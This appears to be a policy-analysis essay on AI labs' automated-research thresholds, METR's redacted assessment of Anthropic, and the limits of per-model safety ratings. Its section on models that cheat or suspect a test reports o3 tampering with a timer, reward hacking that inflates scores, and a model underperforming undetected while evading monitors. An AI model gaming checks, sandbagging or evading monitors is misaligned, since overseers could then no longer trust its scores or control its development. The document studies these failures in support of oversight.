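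Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended progress without AI's help. If Anthropic had a faster stretch in those 19 months, the multiple relevant to the threshold is below 1.9. But Anthropic's staff were already using AI coding tools for part of that time, so progress without them might have been slower than METR's baseline. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it is also reasonable to think that Anthropic was very close to the threshold and that nobody can tell which side it was on.

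### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI and its analysis of the bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

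Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said he shared many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR.

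Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study and accepted the redactions as a necessary tradeoff, though he wanted fewer. He also thought Congress should read the full report, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

McCandlish's argument is strong for research methods, which a rival could copy, but weaker for forecasts. METR listed predictions of future models' scores among the material it could not discuss, and a rival would learn very little from a predicted score about how to achieve it. Letting a committee or regulator read the full report in confidence would avoid most of the problem.

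### Anthropic's grounds for the determination

In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it wasn't relying on its observations of current models. It also removed the sentence telling investors that no current model exceeded the threshold.

Anthropic had good reason to act on a forecast because, as it explained in the filing, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a new model scores well, the research behind it is over, so a company that waits for several such scores will learn of a doubling long after it began. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. The determination goes further than the precautionary ratings of 2025 because Anthropic declared the threshold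 met.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because the company did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. By Zinner's account, it also made no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who didn't read the amended filing could easily have missed one of the company's most important safety decisions.

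Anthropic had a strong legal reason to put the decision in the filing, because companies selling shares to the public must tell buyers about material risks. It was offering shares at $70 to $78, which would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

The share sale also complicates Anthropic's incentives. A High rating for biology brings a company costs and restrictions, but a determination that AI is doubling the pace of research may attract investors as well as alarm them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's first filing as a plan to win by "closing the loop", so that its AI improves its AI, and as a claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to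 pay for safety. These incentives make a company's own word weaker evidence here than it would be for a rating that only costs it money, but they don't show that Anthropic exaggerated. METR, which had no shares to sell, had reached a similar estimate of the pace five days earlier.

### What the determination obliges Anthropic to do

The most ambitious plan that Anthropic's policy ties to this threshold is to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything". The company would record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. Anthropic explained in its filing that as Claude does more of the work, people may lose sight of processes that then become too difficult for any person or group to understand and control.

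Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating what the determination implies. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks, covering the pace of progress, the company's position under its policy, and new security measures.

It is not clear how the policy's other duties apply. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in certain circumstances and to obtain an outside review in others. A model is highly capable if it crosses the automated-research threshold, but in November Anthropic found that the company had crossed it and that Mythos 5.2 had not. If the duties begin with the next model, Anthropic should be able to say which model that is. If they begin only when a particular model can replace the research staff, the November finding has much less effect than it seems to. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not appear close to replacing them.

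### Why a trend doesn't fit a model's rating

Suppose a company releases five models, and each speeds up the company's research by 15% compared with the one before. A tester who compares each model with its predecessor will find a modest improvement every time, but by the fifth model the pace of research will have roughly doubled (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). Giving the fifth model a higher rating than the fourth would be arbitrary, because each of the first four contributed as much to the doubling as the fifth did.

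A change in trend also takes time to detect. If the index that rises by 15 points a year began rising twice as fast, it would gain less than four extra points in three months, which random variation between models could easily hide. After a year it would have gained 15 extra points, which is much harder to miss, but by then the company would already have made the extra year of progress.

Assessments such as Anthropic's Risk Report go out of date quickly. Its section on automated research covers the situation as of 15 July. METR's review of that section appeared 16 weeks later, by which time Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months, and at double the old pace, six months brings as much progress as a year used to.

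Ratings also tend to be tied to a model's public release, which is too late for the risks of automated AI research. Finishing the rating before release makes sense for biological weapons, because the main danger comes when people outside the company can use the model. But AI research speeds up when the company's own staff start to use the model, and the public may get it months later or never. A rule about release doesn't cover that internal use.

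A rating describes how dangerous a model is, but acceleration mainly reduces the time people have to respond. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model arrives sooner, which leaves less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next one. If the pace doubles, a laboratory trial that takes as long as before will end with its models twice as far behind the newest ones.

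Ratings of single models are still useful despite these problems. Testing a model is the right way to find out whether it could replace a research team. But the doubled pace is that of a whole company, including its staff, computers and unreleased models, so it would be more sensible to rate the company on it at fixed intervals, whether or not it had a model to release.

### Models that cheat or suspect a test

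Every method described so far relies on test scores, and a capable model may score well by cheating, as o3 did when it tampered with a timer in METR's tests. Reinforcement learning encourages this whenever it rewards a model for passing an automatic check and fooling the check is easier than doing the task.

Cheating is a particular problem when measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose testers give a model 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves 45 honestly, fails 35, and cheats on 20.

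| How the testers treat the cheating | Success rate | Is the time horizon above eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 45 of 100 (45%) | No |
| Leave those tasks out | 45 of 80 (56%) | Yes |
| Count it as success | 65 of 100 (65%) | Yes |

Each choice is defensible. Counting cheating as failure gives the best estimate of the useful work the model did, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving problems it did not solve, although finding a flaw in a test is also a skill, and a worrying one in a model with access to a company's systems. A single-number threshold is of little use here unless the company also states in advance how it will count cheating.

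Cheating also distorts trends if it becomes more common. For example, if the share of tasks a model solves honestly rises from 50% to 55% in a year, while undetected cheating rises from 2% to 10%, the measured score rises from 52% to 65%. Only five of those 13 points come from honest solutions. This matters for Anthropic's index because METR has warned that it concentrates on easily checked tasks, where reinforcement learning also gives a model the most practice at satisfying a checker.

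A model that suspects it is being tested creates the opposite problem, because it may look safer than it is by behaving better than usual, or less capable by deliberately doing worse. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 more often raised the possibility that it was being tested than the company's other recent models did, and OpenAI's Astra could underperform without being caught when testers told it to evade the monitors. There is no good evidence that either model hid its ability in the tests that determined its rating. But a low score is now weaker evidence of low ability than it was in 2024, when testers' main worry was that they hadn't tried hard enough to get a model to succeed.

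Testers who rate models on automated research also use those models to help with the measuring. METR used most of its free model access from Anthropic to analyse data, and Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan relies on AI to watch AI. Testers can reduce the risk of this by having people check a random sample of the results, or by using a different company's model. Both take time, and human checking doesn't speed up as much as research does.

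### Assessors inside the companies

METR's access to Anthropic expanded quickly in the autumn. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly light review based entirely on the company's private report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. For the assessment that METR published two weeks later, its staff had better evidence, from interviews and internal data. That evidence also included more that Anthropic wanted to keep private, and the company removed a great deal from the assessment.

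Anthropic has since promised to accept embedded assessors, outsiders who would work inside the company for a long period. This is part of the response to Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called on the industry to improve models more slowly. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Mowshowitz reads the first filing as saying that accepting the assessors is the only step Anthropic will take alone. Anthropic wants the other steps to apply to the whole industry.

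McCandlish stressed that METR's study was separate from this promise, but cited the study to argue that outsiders with more access can see problems more clearly. He is right, because an assessor who is there all year can follow internal models as staff begin to use them, and could have questioned "less than a factor of 2" before Anthropic published it. What the assessor may tell the public is a separate question. The most valuable right would be to announce, without the company's permission, that it has crossed a threshold, even if the evidence stays confidential. METR already had most of that freedom, since it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

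### Safety cases, a model held back and a delayed run

OpenAI is rewriting its framework and adding safety cases (reasoned arguments that an activity is safe enough) for training. A safety case for a training run has to address what the finished model can do, and also which systems the model can reach during the run, who is watching it, and what would make the company stop. A similar case for the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in would at least have required someone to argue beforehand that the test environment was secure. A safety case's value depends on who judges it, because a company that wants to begin an expensive run has a strong incentive to find its own argument convincing.

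OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about its alignment, or how reliably it stays within what people want and allow. Risk levels don't measure this. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which was already at the top of the company's scale for cybersecurity. Two models with the same ability can deserve the same rating and still differ greatly in how often they do something nobody authorised. If the rewritten framework set a standard for behaviour as well as ability, outsiders could tell whether OpenAI was applying the same rule to its next model.

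Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run to January isn't tied to any model's rating either. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old pace, a complete six-week halt would lose about as much progress as the company used to make in 12 weeks. Delaying only pre-training may lose much less, because the company could spend the time on reinforcement learning with models it already has.

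A much longer delay would be very expensive. Observer reports that in the filing of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic can use the computers to serve customers instead of training new models, but investors who expect it to stay ahead of its rivals will want it to do both.

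Anthropic is also considering changing its policy so that people stay in control of how it develops frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company told investors that it does not currently expect Claude to be able to design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Requiring human control would be a more useful limit than another speed threshold, because outsiders could ask who approved a particular experiment and whether that person understood it. It would also restrict what Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading, thinks it needs to compete.
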